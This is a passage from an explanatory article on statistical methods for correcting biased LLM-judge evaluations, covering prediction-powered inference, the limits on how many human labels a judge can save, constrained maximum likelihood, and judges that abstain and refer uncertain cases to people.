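Suppose a judge passes 60% of 10,000 responses. In a random sample of 200, the judge passes 122 (61%) and human labellers pass 104 (52%). The judge's estimated bias is 9 points, and subtracting that from 60% gives a corrected pass rate of 51%. The labellers should not see the judge's verdicts. The recommender study's labelling form displayed them, and the paper acknowledges that this makes people more likely to agree with the judge.

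The method gives an unbiased estimate however bad the judge is. Any one estimate can be too high or too low by chance, but estimates from repeated samples would average out to the true rate. This holds only if the human-labeled items are a random sample of the material under test, so labels from last year's model or another domain won't work.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe a tuned version that gives less weight to a judge whose verdicts are poorly correlated with the human ones. With the best weight, it is never less precise than using the human labels alone. The most it can do is multiply the value of each label by:

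1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. The table applies this to three invented judges, assuming a true rate of 50%, 200 human labels and an unlimited number of judge verdicts. The margins of error are for 95% confidence intervals. The 200 labels alone would give a margin of 6.9 points.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Margin with the formula | Margin with tuned inference | 200 labels are worth |
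|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 34 points | 6.8 points | 208 labels |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 8.9 points | 5.5 points | 320 labels |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 3.4 points | 3.0 points | 1,053 labels |

The poorest judge saves almost no human labeling. With the formula, even the middle judge gives a less precise result than averaging the 200 human labels alone. The formula's advantage is that a developer can reuse old labels, but reuse relies on the assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology test.

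### How much labelling a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved that an unbiased method can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts the judge supplies, when the judge's agreement with the true labels is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score. This limit matters most for new models that may be better than any available judge.

They also used real data to calculate how far a judge could, at most, reduce the number of human labels needed. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts always reduced it by less than half. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, simple right-or-wrong verdicts reduced it by more than half only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of these verdicts helped a little.

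A judge can save more human labels when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, which is seldom true of specialist questions that depend on recalled facts. A judge can also have a high agreement rate with humans and save no labels, for example if it accepts every answer.

Correcting judge scores also worked poorly in a test on ordinary chat. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict users' votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They used the human votes for a tenth of each set, or about 41 to 49 comparisons, to correct the judges. The formula gave 90% confidence intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which is nearly useless for a win rate. Tuned prediction-powered inference gave widths of 27 to 30 points. By a standard calculation, the same votes alone would give widths of about 24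 to 26 points, so the judges seem to have added little or nothing.

Lee and colleagues similarly found that none of seven judges on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the formula to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough.

### Constrained maximum likelihood

With few labels, a developer may accept a slightly biased estimate if it varies less. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that makes this trade-off. It looks for the failure rate and the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) that together make all the observed labels most probable. It keeps the judge's two rates within ranges estimated from the human labels.

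For example, if the judge caught 18 of 20 failures that people had identified, the method would keep its estimate of the judge's sensitivity between about 78% and 94%. This rules out error rates that fit the judge's verdicts but are implausible given the human labels. The ranges narrow as more labels are added.

The method assumes that every verdict is a yes or a no, that both sets of responses are random samples from the same generator, and that the judge's error rates are the same in both. The ranges are 75% intervals, so each will miss the true value about a quarter of the time. An error in the estimated false-positive rate biases the result most when failures are rare. At a true failure rate of 5%, the bias is about 19 times as large as that from an equal error in the estimated sensitivity.

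The researchers tested the method on two real tasks:

- **Toxic comments:** Llama 3.1 8B judged whether Qwen2.5 0.5B had classified online comments correctly.
- **Unsafe responses:** Llama 3.3 70B judged whether responses from Alpaca 7B were safe.

The constraints reduced mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true rate, by up to about 9% on both tasks compared with methods such as tuned prediction-powered inference. A second version groups responses by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group. It reduced mean squared error by up to about 23% on comments and 30% on unsafe responses, with the largest reductions when there were the fewest labels.

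Since this kind of error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 9% reduction is worth about 10% more labels, and a 30% reduction about 43% more. That is a useful saving when experts are expensive, but 50 labels would still be worth only about 55 to 72. The generators were small, old models, and neither task required specialist knowledge. The paper's mathematical analysis covers fixed judge error rates, but the experiments used estimated ranges.

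### Judges that abstain

All these methods correct an average. A developer who needs individual verdicts can let the judge decide high-confidence cases and send the rest to people. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to guarantee that the judge's rate of disagreement with people on the cases it decides stays within a chosen limit. They started with a very strict confidence threshold and lowered it step by step, using 500 human-labelled comparisons to estimate the disagreement rate. They stopped before a cautious upper estimate of that rate passed the limit.

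Three judges ran in sequence, from the cheap Mistral 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, and a case moved to the next judge when the current one's confidence was too low. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a target of 90% agreement with human labels, the system decided 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials. GPT-4 Turbo never met the target when it had to decide every case. To meet the target this often, the system had to leave the other 44% of cases for people to judge.

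The system depends on a good measure of confidence. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to state its confidence worked badly, so the researchers showed it example verdicts from five different annotators, one annotator at a time, and averaged the resulting probabilities. This roughly halved the gap between confidence and actual agreement.

Newer models can still be confidently wrong. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna had to match legal questions with court holdings from a list. When the list had no correct holding, it still chose one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Rejecting answers below 90% confidence removed many of the mistakes, but finding a suitable threshold required labelled data. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) sends a specialised grading model's uncertain cases to a stronger LLM. However, on prose without a reference, every LLM judge tested was confident even though its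 accuracy was close to chance, so those cases need human readers.

Low confidence can also mean two things. A judge may be unable to predict how experts would rate an answer, or it may correctly predict that they would disagree. Another label will improve the judge's predictions much only in the first case. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separated the two kinds of uncertainty statistically, using GPT-5.6 Terra and 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Sending people the cases with the highest estimated uncertainty of the first kind removed 83% more error than sending those with the highest total uncertainty. But a much simpler rule, choosing the cases with the fewest existing labels, did about as well.

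Referred cases should not also be used to correct an average, because they are not a random sample. The judge's error rate on difficult cases is a poor guide to its error rate on the ones it accepted. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to one kind of non-random sampling, in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next. Most developers will find it simpler to have experts label a separate random sample that includes cases the judge scored with high confidence.

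### What correction cannot repair

The true average does not show which verdicts are wrong. In the first example, the judge passes 600 of 1,000 responses, and 150 of those are bad. The formula lowers the pass rate to 50%, but a user who receives one of the 600 still has a one-in-four chance of getting a bad answer. A judge with a small overall bias can also make many mistakes. The judge in the recommender study made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which largely cancelled out, so the overall rate was only 4 points too low.

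Correction also needs labellers who can recognise the errors. If laypeople approve the advice to treat itching in late pregnancy with moisturiser, the method will count that answer as good. More labels from the same people would only make the wrong estimate look more precise. In medicine, law and finance, the labels therefore have to come from experts, even though the judge was meant to save their time.

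For fiction, the corrected score depends on who supplies the labels. Labels from Chakrabarty and Dhillon's writers and from their lay readers would correct the same judge towards opposite conclusions. For safety tests, the score depends on whether the labels count attempts to comply or usable harmful content. Statistical correction can bring a judge's average into line with either standard, but the developer has to choose one before labelling starts.
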